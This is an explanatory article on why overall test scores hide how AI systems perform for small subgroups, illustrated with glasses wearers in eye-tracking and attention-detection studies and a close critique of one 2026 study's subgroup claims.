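# Small subgroups in test sets and what performance scores can show about them

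## What does an overall test score say about a small subgroup?

Developers usually test an AI system on data they kept out of its training and count how often it gives the right answer. They tend to report one score for everyone in the test. When only a few of those people wear glasses, have dark skin, or are over 80, the score depends almost entirely on how the system does with everyone else, and it can be high even if the system fails for those few. Developers can score a small group separately, but a score based on three or four people may be far from the system's true accuracy for that group.

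In *Safeguarding Privacy*, Bodonhelyi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge from webcam video whether a student on an online course was bored, disengaged or letting their mind wander, and tested the models on five sets of video. Reflections on glasses can cover the eyes, so the researchers scored students with and without glasses separately, but one of the five test sets had only one student who wore glasses.

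### How a test produces a score

A *test set* is the data that developers keep out of training and use only to measure how well a model works. The people in it are the *participants*. Each scored item is a *recording*, which in the attention study is a ten-second video clip. One participant usually supplies many recordings. A *subgroup* is the set of participants who share an attribute, such as wearing glasses.

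Take a test set of 100 recordings. In 30 of them the student's mind really had wandered, so the *positive share*, the fraction of recordings that truly belong to the class the model looks for, is 30%. The model flags 40 recordings, and the outcomes fall into four cells:

| | Model flags mind wandering | Model does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind had wandered | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Student was attentive | 16 | 54 | 70 |
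| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

*Accuracy* is the fraction of all recordings that the model labels correctly, (24 + 54) / 100, or 78%. *Precision* is the fraction of its flags that are right, 24 / 40, or 60%. *Recall* is the fraction of real cases that it flags, 24 / 30, or 80%. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 68.6%. It is closer to the lower of the two than to the higher. A model with 90% recall and 10% precision has an F1 of 18%, while the ordinary average is 50%.

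Researchers report F1 in tasks like this one because accuracy can make a poor model look good. A program that never flagged a recording would be right about all 70 attentive ones, for an accuracy of 70%, but would catch no mind wandering.

### The overall score as a weighted sum

Overall accuracy obeys a simple identity. Count the correct answers in each subgroup, add them up and divide by the number of recordings, and the result is

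overall accuracy = sum over subgroups of (subgroup's share of the test set × accuracy for that subgroup).

Suppose a test set contains 20 recordings from each of 100 people, 5 of whom wear glasses. The model is right 95% of the time for people without glasses and 50% of the time, the same as a coin toss, for people with them. Its overall accuracy is then 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 50%, or 92.75%. That is only 2.25 points below the 95% it would score if it worked as well for people with glasses as for everyone else. Even if the model were wrong every time for people with glasses, its overall accuracy would be 90.25%.

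A small subgroup's accuracy is hard to infer from the overall score. If all we know is that the overall accuracy is 92.75% and that 5% of the recordings come from wearers, the accuracy for wearers could be anything from 0% to 100%. It would be 0% if the model were right 97.6% of the time for the others, and 100% if it were right 92.4% of the time for them. A subgroup's error rate can be no higher than the overall error rate divided by the subgroup's share of the test set, so the overall score guarantees the subgroup a minimum accuracy above zero only when the overall error rate is smaller than that share. For example, an overall accuracy of 98% would guarantee the wearers at least 60%, since their error rate could be at most 2% divided by 5%, or 40%.

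The same weights affect which models get built. Even without intending to, a developer who picks the model with the higher overall accuracy will accept a loss of up to 19 points for the wearers in return for a one-point gain for everybody else, because 95 is 19 times 5.

The shares in the identity are shares of recordings, which differ from shares of people when some participants supply more recordings than others. In the Colorado collection, one of the five that Bodonhelyi and colleagues used, people averaged about 25 recordings each, but 15 of the 130 had four or fewer and four had more than 80. The researchers dropped participants with four or fewer, but a person with 80 recordings still counts sixteen times as much as a person with five.

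The number of recordings each person supplies can change the overall accuracy considerably, even when the model and the people stay the same. In the earlier example of 5 wearers and 95 others, if each of the others supplies 25 recordings and each wearer supplies 5, the wearers' share of the recordings falls to about 1% and the overall accuracy is 94.5%. If each wearer supplies 80 instead, their share is 14% and the overall accuracy drops to 88.5%.

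Statisticians know this problem from trials that assign whole hospitals or schools to a treatment. *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a consensus framework for such trials, distinguishes an average that weights every individual equally from one that weights every cluster equally. In a test of attention detection, the recordings correspond to individuals and the participants to clusters. The two averages differ when large clusters have different outcomes from small ones, which *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* calls "informative cluster size". Averaging within each participant and then across participants gives every participant the same weight. The resulting figure is usually more relevant to a prospective user who wonders whether attention detection will work for someone like them.

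The identity holds exactly for accuracy, and also for recall if each subgroup's share is calculated only from the recordings that truly belong to the class. It does not hold for F1, which depends on the share of positives in each subgroup.

### Where separate scoring came from

With *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) did much to make separate scoring of subgroups familiar in AI. They tested three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Existing benchmarks were of little use for scoring subgroups separately. IJB-A, a US government benchmark of 500 public figures, included only about 22 darker-skinned women (4.4%). Buolamwini and Gebru therefore assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, about 270 of them darker-skinned women.

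The three programs had overall accuracies between 87.9% and 93.7% on these photographs. Their error rates were between 20.8% and 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

Microsoft's results also allow a check of the weighted sum on real data:

| Subgroup | Accuracy of Microsoft's program | Share of the parliament photographs | Share of IJB-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 79.2% | 21.3% | 4.4% |
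| Darker-skinned men | 94.0% | 25.0% | 16.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 98.3% | 23.3% | 20.2% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 100% | 30.3% | 59.4% |
| Weighted sum | | 93.7% | 97.8% |

With the parliamentarians' shares, the sum matches the overall accuracy that Buolamwini and Gebru reported. With IJB-A's shares, the same program would score 97.8% while getting one darker-skinned woman in five wrong. IBM's program would rise from 87.9% to 94.9% while getting one darker-skinned woman in three wrong. These figures come only from changing the shares. Real scores on IJB-A would probably have been lower, because its photographs vary more in pose and lighting. But the calculation shows how a vendor could have tested in good faith on a respected benchmark and seen no sign of a problem.

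*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers publish a short document with each model, giving its results by group and by combination of groups. It recommended including confidence intervals where possible. These are ranges calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. The proposal had precedents in medicine. Drug trials that enrolled only men had led to overdosing in women, and in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration began to require trial results by age, race and gender.

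Computing a performance score separately for each subgroup is usually called *disaggregated evaluation*. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) credits the term to *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021), though Mitchell and colleagues had already listed it among their keywords. Barocas and colleagues added a systematic account of the choices involved, such as who runs the evaluation, on which groups and with what data. In their example of why such evaluation is needed, 90 data points come from group A and 10 from group B. A system that is right about all of A and wrong about all of B still has an accuracy of 90%.

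They also thought most of the well-known evaluations of this kind were best read as exploratory, because a conclusive evaluation of how a system will perform for future users needs a test set roughly balanced across the groups, with enough data on each.

By 2025, scoring subgroups separately was so common that warnings focused on doing it carelessly. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that even the best possible model will often score differently across subgroups because the subgroups differ in their characteristics or in how common the outcome is. They also show that the comparison can be invalid if the people in the data are an unrepresentative selection. For example, if the only glasses wearers who volunteered for an attention study had thin, non-reflective lenses, their score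 would be correct for them but would not represent glasses wearers in general.

### Three faults that go by the same name

The complaint that a test set contains "too few" glasses wearers can mean three different things, and the repairs are different too.

An overall score can give subgroups the wrong weights for the people who will use the system. In the Colorado collection, 12 of 130 participants (9%) wore glasses, while Bodonhelyi and colleagues cite a figure of 48% for the European population in 2020. If the smaller group's share in the earlier example rises to 48%, and the model is still right 95% of the time for the larger group and 50% for the smaller, overall accuracy falls from 92.75% to 73.4%. The higher figure describes the test set accurately but overstates how well the model would do in a classroom where half the students wear glasses. Weighting the subgroup scores by each group's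 share of the users corrects this, provided that the subgroup scores are themselves sound.

A small subgroup's own score is often too noisy to use. With five wearers and one recording each, only six scores are possible, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20. If the true rate is 50%, no possible score matches it, and one lucky guess moves the result by 20 points. Large test sets can also contain very small subgroups. Herlihy and colleagues describe a test set of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by gender, age and ethnicity gave 32 subgroups, 8 of which had fewer than ten patients. Analysts commonly leave such subgroups out or merge them into an "other" category, which removes the noise but also the information about how each subgroup scored.

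A subgroup may also be absent from the test set, so that it has no score. The overall accuracy would then be the same whether the model always worked for these people or never did. This can happen by chance in a small test set, or because of how the test was designed. Some eye-tracking studies have excluded people with glasses because the equipment was hard to calibrate for them. Barocas and colleagues describe a less visible form of exclusion. If evaluators test a face-identification program only on images in which other software has already found a face, they leave out the people whose faces that software misses.

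A group can also be partly missing from a test set. If none of the wearers' recordings shows mind wandering, accuracy can be calculated for the wearers but recall cannot, because there were no cases to detect. This could well happen with only one or two wearers in a test set, since 15 of the 130 people in the Colorado collection never reported mind wandering. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to state whether any relevant group was missing from the test data, which seems the least a reader needs.

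### Few people in training, few people in testing

All three faults concern the test set. A shortage of glasses wearers in the training data is a different problem. It can cause a model to fail, whereas a shortage in the test set keeps anyone from discovering the failure. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, call the training data problem representation bias and the test set problem evaluation bias. They read the *Gender Shades* results as a case of both. The programs probably did badly on darker-skinned women because the training data contained too few of them, and the benchmarks of the day "failed to discover and penalize this".

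The two shortages tend to occur together because developers usually split a single collection into training and test sets. If a collection of 130 people includes 12 wearers and a random tenth of the people go into the test set, it will contain about one wearer on average. But the shortages can also occur separately. A developer who recruits forty more wearers and puts them all into training may well end up with a model that works for people with glasses, but will have no way to show it. If all forty went into the test set instead, the developer could measure the model's performance on wearers much better, but the model itself would not improve.

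Representative sampling doesn't prevent either problem. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group making up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a representative sample, and that may be too few examples to learn from. Weighting groups by frequency can cause a similar problem during training. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky note in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (2022) that two published methods for training fairer models weight each group's fairness by its frequency, and so give less weight to the small groups that arguably need attention most.

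More training data does not always help, either. Suresh and Guttag describe two hypothetical colleagues. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and it improves when she adds more pictures of women. The other has a program that underrates female job candidates, and adding more women's records changes nothing because the human ratings in those records are skewed. Glasses could resemble either case. A model trained on few people with glasses may improve with more of them, but if a reflection covers the eyes in a recording, extra training clips will not recover the direction of the gaze from it.

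## Why might a system that reads faces or eyes work less well for people with glasses?

Software that reads faces usually works in two steps. *Landmark detection* finds fixed points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the edges of the eyelids. *Gaze estimation* then works out where the person is looking, either from the position of the iris relative to those points or directly from the pixels around the eye.

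Small errors in locating the eye can cause large errors in gaze estimates. When an eye turns by one degree, the center of its pupil moves about 0.17 millimeters. Suppose a person sits 60 centimeters from a webcam with a 60-degree field of view and an image 640 pixels wide. Each pixel then covers about 1.1 millimeters of the face, so a one-degree turn moves the pupil by about a sixth of a pixel. If an estimate relied on a single landmark, an error of one pixel in that landmark would put the estimate off by about six degrees, or 6 centimeters on the screen. Real systems do much better because they combine information from many pixels, but they need a clear view of the eye.

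### What lenses and frames do to the image

Reflections are the most obvious problem. Each surface of an uncoated plastic lens reflects about 4% of the light that hits it. A white page on a laptop screen has a brightness of around 250 candelas per square meter, so its reflection has a brightness of 10, or 20 where the reflections from the two surfaces overlap. A dark iris in an ordinarily lit room has a brightness of perhaps 5, so the reflection can obscure it. The reflection also changes whenever the page or the head moves. Lamps and windows cause similar reflections. A good anti-reflective coating removes most of the reflected light.

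Most laboratory eye trackers shine infrared light at the eye and compare the position of the pupil with that of the light's reflection on the cornea. Glasses also reflect the light, and the tracker can mistake these reflections for the one on the cornea.

Lenses also bend light, which makes the eye behind them look smaller if they correct short-sightedness and larger if they correct long-sightedness. At 15 millimetres from the pupil, a lens of −4 dioptres shrinks the eye's image by about 6%, and one of −8 dioptres by about 11%. The visible movements of the iris shrink too, so a model that measures them against the rest of the face will underestimate how far the person has looked to the side. Calibration, in which the user looks at known points on the screen, can correct much of this error. But the correction becomes less accurate when the head turns or the glasses slip, because the camera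 then sees the eye through a different part of the lens.

Frames hide parts of the face. A thick rim can cover the upper eyelid, and the side arm can cover the outer corner of the eye. Landmark detectors generally still give a position for a hidden point, but they estimate it from the shape of the rest of the face, and the estimate looks like any other measurement.

Tinted lenses reduce the contrast between the pupil, the iris and the white of the eye, and dark sunglasses can remove it entirely in an ordinary camera's image. Infrared cameras work better with some sunglasses because many tints let infrared light through. A program that recognizes people by the whole face should be less affected by these effects than one that tracks the eyes, because it can still use the nose, mouth and jaw.

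### How large the effect is

The best measurement for webcams is in *How Well Does Webcam Eye Tracking Work "in the Wild"?* (Belopolsky and Perdreau, 2026). The researchers tested Chiasm, a commercial eye tracker that runs on an ordinary webcam, with 505 people who took part from home on their own computers. Both researchers are co-founders and shareholders of the company that makes Chiasm, and the company paid for the study. That is a reason for caution about their comparisons with rival products, but less of a concern for their finding about glasses, which is unfavorable to Chiasm.

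Participants calibrated the tracker and then looked at nine pulsating points as a first check. They then looked at thirteen static points, played a shooting game that encouraged them to move their heads, and looked at thirteen static points again. At each point, the researchers measured the distance on the screen between the target and the estimated gaze. Software classified 42 participants as wearing glasses and 463 as not.

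| Block | Mean error with glasses | Mean error without | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine pulsating points | 2.90 cm | 2.36 cm | 0.54 cm (23%) |
| Thirteen static points, before the game | 4.06 cm | 3.11 cm | 0.95 cm (31%) |
| Thirteen static points, after the game | 4.95 cm | 3.73 cm | 1.22 cm (33%) |

The difference between the groups was much larger than would be likely by chance (F(1,503) = 13.50, p < 0.001). The gap seems to widen from block to block, which would be expected if calibration loses accuracy faster for people wearing glasses, but the widening was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

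The overall mean on the first block was 2.39 cm, only 0.03 cm worse than the mean for people without glasses, so a reader who saw only the overall mean would not have known about the 23% gap.

Forty-two wearers were enough to detect a gap here, partly because the outcome is how far each estimate missed, which is more informative than a right-or-wrong score. Each person also contributes one value per block, averaged over nine or thirteen points, which removes much of the noise within a person. The gap is also sizeable. The F value implies that people's average errors had a standard deviation of about 1.5 cm, and the gap averaged over the three blocks is 0.90 cm, or 0.6 of that. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.4 cm.

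If the study had included four people with glasses instead of 42, with the same gap and spread, the interval would have run from about −0.6 to 2.4 cm. The researchers could not have told whether glasses made the tracker worse. Adding another thousand people without glasses would hardly have helped, because nearly all of the uncertainty would have come from the four people with glasses.

This calculation assumes that errors vary as much among wearers as among everyone else. They may well vary more, since some lenses reflect a lot of light and others hardly any. If the standard deviation were twice as large for wearers, the interval with 42 wearers would stretch from just above zero to about 1.8 cm, so we would still find a gap but know much less about its size.

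The study also did not assign glasses at random, so something else about the wearers could explain part of the gap. Age showed no reliable relationship with error, but the type of computer did. On the first block, the mean error was 2.88 cm for desktop users and 2.31 cm for laptop users. That difference is about as large as the one for glasses, so it could explain the whole gap only if nearly all the wearers had used desktops and nearly everyone else laptops. Testing the same people with and without their glasses would show whether the glasses themselves increase error, at least for people who can see the screen without them.

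Other evidence also suggests that glasses make these systems less accurate, though little of it is both independent and detailed. Belopolsky and Perdreau report that the company iMotions tested its own webcam tracker on 255 people and found that glasses were the only factor that significantly worsened accuracy. For eye tracking with dedicated equipment, Bodonhelyi and colleagues cite a 2010 user study by Dahlberg in which errors were 20% higher for people with glasses, and other researchers who attribute such errors to thick lenses and glare. They also cite driver-monitoring researchers who built a neural network in 2020 just to remove glasses from images of drivers before estimating their gaze, which suggests that glasses were more than a minor problem.

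### How many people wear glasses

In the US National Health Interview Survey for 2016 and 2017, 64.0% of adults said they wore glasses or contact lenses, according to NORC's *NHIS Summary Data Report for the Vision & Eye Health Surveillance System*. The share was 46.2% at ages 18 to 39 and 84.9% at ages 65 to 84. Using the same survey, Reuben and Elgaddal (2021) report in *QuickStats* that the share among children aged 2 to 17 was 25.3% in 2019.

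The American question combines glasses and contact lenses, although the difference matters for what a camera sees. Statistics Netherlands' *62 percent of the population sometimes wear glasses* gives separate Dutch figures for 2022, when 61.6% of people aged 4 and over sometimes wore glasses and 12.5% wore contact lenses, with some people wearing both. Contact lenses are less common in Europe as a whole. Industry data for 2022, in AOP's *EuromContact sees numbers of contact lens wearers rise in Europe* (2023), put soft-lens wearers at 6.6% of people aged 15 to 64 in the countries covered, from 4.35% in Germany to 13.52% in Denmark.

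For a system meant for university students, the best guide is probably the Dutch figure of 38% for ages 20 to 29. For a system meant for drivers of all ages, the figure would be well over half. The share of people wearing glasses in test sets can be much lower. Only 8% of Chiasm's participants and 9% of those in the Colorado collection counted as wearing glasses. Some people may have worn contact lenses that day or taken their glasses off, and the software in the Chiasm study may have missed thin frames.

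### Studies that turn wearers away

Some studies deliberately exclude people with glasses. *Take it sitting down*, a study of brain activity during free viewing, excluded them because of glare in its wearable eye tracker. *Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels* did so because scratches and reflections interfere with eye tracking. It also excluded everyone over 65, because drooping eyelids hinder calibration. An age limit like that removes more glasses wearers, since more than 90% of people over 55 in the Netherlands wear glasses at least sometimes. Studies that exclude glasses often allow soft contact lenses, as in *Gaze-dependent evidence accumulation predicts multi-alternative risky choice behaviour* and *Gaze behavior in response to affect during natural social interactions*.

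These examples don't establish how common the practice is. It is easy to defend in a psychology experiment, where the tracker is only an instrument and the researchers want clean data, but harder to defend when the research concerns the technology itself. *AiGet* (2025) tested an everyday AI assistant for smart glasses on twelve volunteers, none of whom wore spectacles. *A dataset of eye gaze images for calibration-free eye tracking*, which offers data for augmented-reality headsets, covers 25 people, ten of them with contact lenses and none with glasses.

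Excluding people who wear glasses can also distort comparisons between products. Belopolsky and Perdreau note that a rival gaze model, FAZE, was tested on data without glasses wearers, so Chiasm's lead over it may be larger than it looks. That is a fair point, but leaving glasses wearers out of Chiasm's own results would have improved its mean error by only 0.03 cm, because there were so few of them.

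Some researchers include people who need glasses but replace the glasses. In *Localizing, describing, interpreting*, participants took off their glasses and wore an eye tracker with lenses within 0.25 dioptres of their prescription. *An Eye-Tracking Dataset for Viewing Distance Categories in Real-World Scenarios* (2026) describes a similar setup with attachable lenses. This lets short-sighted people take part, but the results don't show how well a tracker would work with their own glasses.

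### A mixed group with unreliable labels

Glasses vary widely in how they affect a camera's image of the face or eyes. One person may wear weak, coated lenses in a thin wire frame, and another may wear −8 dioptre lenses in thick black plastic. A test set with three wearers cannot represent this range, and the score for glasses wearers depends heavily on which three are included.

Sunglasses widen the range further. Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, examined 3,437 images labeled as showing glasses in FFHQ, a widely used collection of face photographs. They corrected the labels to 2,636 images with what they call reading glasses, 762 with sunglasses and 39 with no glasses. More than a fifth of the "glasses" images showed sunglasses, which few students wear while watching a lecture, so a score on this group would be weak evidence of how well a system works for students who wear glasses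 in a lecture.

The original labels came from Microsoft's automatic face-analysis service. Liang and colleagues became suspicious when their method grouped together faces without glasses. They had people check all 3,437 images that the software had labeled as showing glasses, and 125 labels (3.6%) were corrected. Of these images, 65 actually showed sunglasses, 21 reading glasses and 39 no glasses. The software had labeled face paint and the shadows of hat brims as glasses. Because the check covered only images labeled as showing glasses, it couldn't show how many wearers the software had missed.

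Asking people whether they wear glasses may also give the wrong answer for a particular recording. NORC compared the same American adults' answers to two similar questions. About 3% of those who said they currently wore glasses or contact lenses answered no when asked whether they wore glasses, and 6% of those who said they wore neither answered yes. Some of these people probably wore only contact lenses, and others may have used glasses only for certain tasks.

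Labelling error rates of a few percent mostly do little harm in a large subgroup, but they can matter a good deal in a subgroup of ten. In the earlier example, a model is right 50% of the time for wearers and 95% for everyone else. If one of the ten supposed wearers has no glasses, the subgroup's expected score rises from 50% to 54.5%. Each such error shrinks the measured gap by a tenth of its true size, so the expected score is 59% with two errors and 63.5% with three.

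Failing to label someone as a glasses wearer can raise or lower the score for wearers. Suppose each of ten wearers supplies one recording and the model gets five right. If the labels miss one wearer, the score for the remaining nine is 44% if the model was right about the missing person and 56% if it was wrong.

Errors in labeling who wears glasses also distort the smaller group's score more. Suppose a system scores 50% on the ten people with glasses in a test set and 95% on the 190 without. If the labeling software is wrong about 3% of people in each group, it will wrongly add about six people to the glasses subgroup and will probably miss none of the ten wearers. The subgroup then has 16 members and an expected score of 67% instead of 50%. The score for everyone else stays at about 95%, so the apparent gap shrinks from 45 points to 28.

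The same thing could have happened in the Chiasm study, where software also labeled who wore glasses. If it wrongly counted some bare faces as wearers, the true gap is probably larger than the measured one. Someone could check the labels by eye in an afternoon, but they would need to look at all 505 people, since checking only the 42 labeled as wearers would not reveal any wearers the software had missed.

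## What did one study learn from test sets with one to eight glasses wearers?

The study that Bodonhelyi and colleagues posted in February 2026 is mostly about privacy. Developers of attention detection normally gather video of students' faces on one server and train a model there. The researchers tested an alternative called *federated learning*, in which each student's computer trains its own copy of the model and sends the server that copy but not the video. The server then combines the copies into a single model. The researchers report that federated models did better than centralized ones in four of their five collections of video.

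The researchers compared students with and without glasses only for centralized models, so we don't know how well the federated models, which they recommend, work for students who wear glasses. They could not have made this comparison for federated models on the Korean collection, because the federated test set contained no wearers.

### Five collections and one design

| Collection | What the model looks for | Source of the labels | People | Wearing glasses | Recordings |
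|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Mind wandering while reading | Students, when they noticed it | 130 | 12 | 3,303 |
| Korea | Mind wandering while watching | Students, when a program asked | 15 | 7 | 1,220 |
| Germany | Mind wandering while watching | Students, when a program asked | 77 | 24 | 939 |
| EngageNet | Disengagement while watching | Questionnaire | 99 | 33 | 9,004 |
| DAiSEE | Boredom while watching | Outside annotators | 112 | 54 | 8,925 |

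Bodonhelyi and colleagues trained a separate model of the same design for each collection. Two existing programs, OpenFace and EmoNet, turn each of a recording's 124 frames into numbers. OpenFace locates facial landmarks and estimates gaze, while EmoNet is a neural network for recognizing emotions. The main model receives 520 numbers per frame, eight describing gaze and the rest from EmoNet. A further network processes the frames in order, forwards and backwards, and a last step turns its output into a prediction for the whole recording.

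The researchers kept roughly a tenth of the people out of training in most collections, and three of the 15 people in the Korean one. They chose these people at random, then adjusted the selection by hand for the glasses analysis when they noticed how unevenly the glasses wearers were distributed.

### High confidence in the wrong place

OpenFace attaches a confidence value between 0 and 1 to each frame. The researchers discarded recordings in which OpenFace lost the face for ten frames in a row, or for more than thirty frames in total. This removes recordings in which the software detects its own failure, but the software misses some failures. In one picture the researchers show, a student's glasses reflect the screen and OpenFace has put the eyes in the wrong place, with a confidence above 0.97. Its confidence is also above 0.97 for a student without glasses whose eyes it has found correctly.

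To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran OpenFace on Eyeblink8, a set of eight webcam videos of four people that includes the true positions of the eye corners. In three of the videos, OpenFace misplaced the eye corners by more than ten pixels in over 200 frames, or 2% to 3% of the total. In the earlier webcam example, ten pixels covered about a centimeter of the face. OpenFace's average confidence in these three videos was 0.978 or 0.979, about the same as in the videos it tracked almost perfectly.

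However, nobody in those three videos wore glasses. Only one of the eight videos shows a person with glasses, and OpenFace tracked it well. Its average error was 1.18 pixels, compared with 1.04 for the same person without glasses, and the error never exceeded ten pixels. That video had the lowest average confidence of the eight, 0.972.

The measurements therefore support a general warning that OpenFace can give wrong results with high confidence, but they don't link the problem to glasses. The one picture is the study's only direct evidence for that link. The single good video doesn't rule out a problem with glasses either, since that person's lenses may not have caught the light.

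The fault may also be specific to the software version. The researchers used OpenFace 2.2.0, though a successor already existed. *OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a new model trained on varied head poses, lighting conditions and video resolutions.

### How the glasses features work

Bodonhelyi and colleagues let the model learn when gaze was worth using instead of ignoring it for everyone who wears glasses, since many wearers' eyes are visible most of the time. They trained an image-recognition network to tell faces with glasses from faces without, and it reached an F1 of 99.57% on its own test set. The network represents each frame as 256 numbers. The researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation of each number over the recording and fed them into the last step of the attention model.

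It is doubtful that this design can do what they wanted. They describe the last step as a single linear layer, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = (weights × output of the sequence network) + (weights × glasses features) + constant.

In such a layer, the glasses features can raise or lower a person's score, making the model more or less likely to flag that person. They can't make the model rely less on gaze for that person, because the weights on the sequence network's output are the same for everyone. A last step with several layers could allow this adjustment. The caption of the researchers' model diagram mentions layers in the plural, so the actual program may be more flexible than the description.

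### Scores with and without glasses

These are the results before the researchers added the glasses features:

| Collection | Wearers among people tested | Positive recordings from wearers | Positive recordings from others | F1 for wearers | F1 for others | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 3 of 13 | 11 | 89 | 24.6% | 53.1% | −28.5 |
| Korea | 1 of 3 | 23 | 13 | 24.2% | 13.8% | +10.4 |
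| Germany | 2 of 8 | 12 | 26 | 58.7% | 48.0% | +10.7 |
| EngageNet | 4 of 16 | 147 | 161 | 36.7% | 57.9% | −21.2 |
| DAiSEE | 8 of 12 | 104 | 54 | 33.5% | 5.6% | +27.9 |

The researchers give only the total number of positive recordings in each test set, but the split between wearers and others can be calculated from their recall figures. In the German test set, the model found 60.5% of the 38 positive recordings overall, 75.0% of those from wearers, and 53.8% of those from others. These figures are consistent only if 12 of the 38 recordings came from wearers.

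Glasses wearers scored lower than non-wearers in two collections, Colorado and EngageNet, and higher in the other three. Someone who saw only the first two would probably conclude that glasses cause trouble, as the researchers expected. In DAiSEE, one of the other three, the small subgroup is the four people without glasses, and their score of 5.6% is the lowest in the table.

The two low scores for wearers also come from different kinds of error. In EngageNet, the model missed much of the wearers' disengagement, with a recall of 27.3% against 55.4% for the others, while precision was similar for both groups. In Colorado, the model detected more of the wearers' mind wandering, with a recall of 70.9% against 58.2%, but only 15.0% of its detections for wearers were correct, against 49.9% for the others. It found about eight of the wearers' eleven positive recordings and raised more than forty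 false alarms. Wearers would score higher than the others in four of the five collections if we compared recall instead of F1. The F1 scores in the table are also affected by any difference between the groups in the share of positive recordings.

The paper gives two different totals for the positive recordings from Germany. The summary of the collections lists 256, but the appendix lists 317 in the training data and 38 in the test set, or 355 in total. The summary and appendix agree for the other four collections. The larger total is almost certainly right, because it makes 37.8% of the recordings positive, which is closer than the 27.3% implied by 256 to the shares reported in two other works on the same data. Bühler (2024), in *Multimodal Machine Learning for Automated Assessment of Attention-Related Processes during Learning*, the thesis that describes the German data, counted 505 reports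 of mind wandering among 1,284 answers, or 39.3%. Bodonhelyi, Curinier and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Mind Wandering Detection in Educational Settings*, used a slightly different selection of the data and had 320 positives among 791 recordings, or 40.5%. The error doesn't affect the comparison by glasses, because the recall figures match 38 positives in the test set to the last decimal.

### What the glasses features changed

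| Collection | F1 for wearers | F1 for others | F1 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 24.6% → 26.9% | 53.1% → 50.1% | 45.9% → 45.2% |
| Korea | 24.2% → 16.3% | 13.8% → 12.8% | 20.8% → 14.7% |
| Germany | 58.7% → 54.3% | 48.0% → 42.4% | 52.0% → 47.1% |
| EngageNet | 36.7% → 58.7% | 57.9% → 48.8% | 49.4% → 53.1% |
| DAiSEE | 33.5% → 31.1% | 5.6% → 21.6% | 25.6% → 26.9% |

Only three of the ten subgroup scores rose, each for a group of three or four people. No collection showed improvement in both groups.

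The 22-point rise for wearers in EngageNet is the best result for the new features, because precision and recall both went up, but it comes from only four people. Recall rose from 27.3% to 51.9% of 147 positive recordings, a gain of about 36 recordings. Each wearer supplied about 37 on average, so the whole increase in recall could have come from one student whose disengagement the first model always missed and the second always caught. A table of scores for each person would show whether that happened. When the researchers retrained the models with other random seeds and tested them on the same four people, the scores had a standard deviation of 15 to 19 points. The score for the twelve people without glasses fell by nine points.

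The gain in DAiSEE is more surprising, because features meant to handle reflections mainly helped people without glasses. The model's recall for those four people rose from 13.0% to 77.0%, but its precision reached only 12.6%, so about seven in eight flags were wrong. The model seems to have become more likely to flag these people rather than better at detecting their boredom, and a linear last step would allow that kind of change.

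The overall gains are small. On EngageNet, F1 for everyone rose by 3.7 points, from 49.4% to 53.1%. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers report 51.4% for the same type of model without glasses features, on a test set with the same numbers of people, wearers and positive recordings, which would make the gain 1.7 points. On DAiSEE, F1 rose by 1.3 points, but the researchers calculated that the model's F1 was barely above chance.

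### Claims and cautions

In their introduction, Bodonhelyi and colleagues say that their method delivers "comparable model performance for both groups of learners". In the discussion, they add that the glasses features improved performance for people with and without glasses in two collections. These collections must be EngageNet and DAiSEE, where the overall scores rose. But in each, performance fell for one of the two groups.

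The best argument for the first claim is that the difference between the groups shrank in four of the five collections. In DAiSEE it fell from 27.9 points to 9.5, and in EngageNet from 21.2 to 9.9, though the EngageNet wearers went from scoring lower than the non-wearers to scoring higher. In Korea it shrank because the only wearer's score fell by eight points, which is not an improvement. In Colorado it was still 23 points, with scores of 27% and 50%, which few people would call comparable.

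The researchers are more careful in their results section, where they advise caution about the benefit of the glasses features because the test sets had only one wearer in Korea, two in Germany and three in Colorado. They ask for larger, more balanced samples and repeat the warning in their limitations. But these are the three collections in which the overall score did not improve. They don't mention that the large gain in EngageNet rests on four people, or that the one in DAiSEE rests on four people without glasses.

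In their conclusion, they attribute the lack of benefit for mind wandering to the small number of wearers in the data. This may be partly right, because the training data for EngageNet and DAiSEE included 29 and 46 wearers, while the other three datasets had between 6 and 22, so the models for mind wandering had fewer examples to learn the effect of glasses from. But a small test group can make a useless feature look useful as easily as it can hide a useful one, so the same doubt should apply to the gains.

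### Glasses, individuals, task or chance

The scores accurately describe how these models performed on 52 particular people, 18 of whom wore glasses. Several explanations for the differences between wearers and others fit the data, and we can't tell from this study which is correct.

Glasses may well make these models worse. The mixed results don't rule that out, because differences between individuals could easily hide a modest effect. There is also reason to expect a modest effect in this design, even if reflections ruin the gaze estimates. Only eight of the 520 inputs describe gaze, and models trained on those eight alone learned almost nothing and predicted the more common class. Glare and frames could still disturb the other 512 inputs, which come from the face as a whole. The Chiasm study, with 42 wearers, is much better evidence that glasses harm gaze tracking itself.

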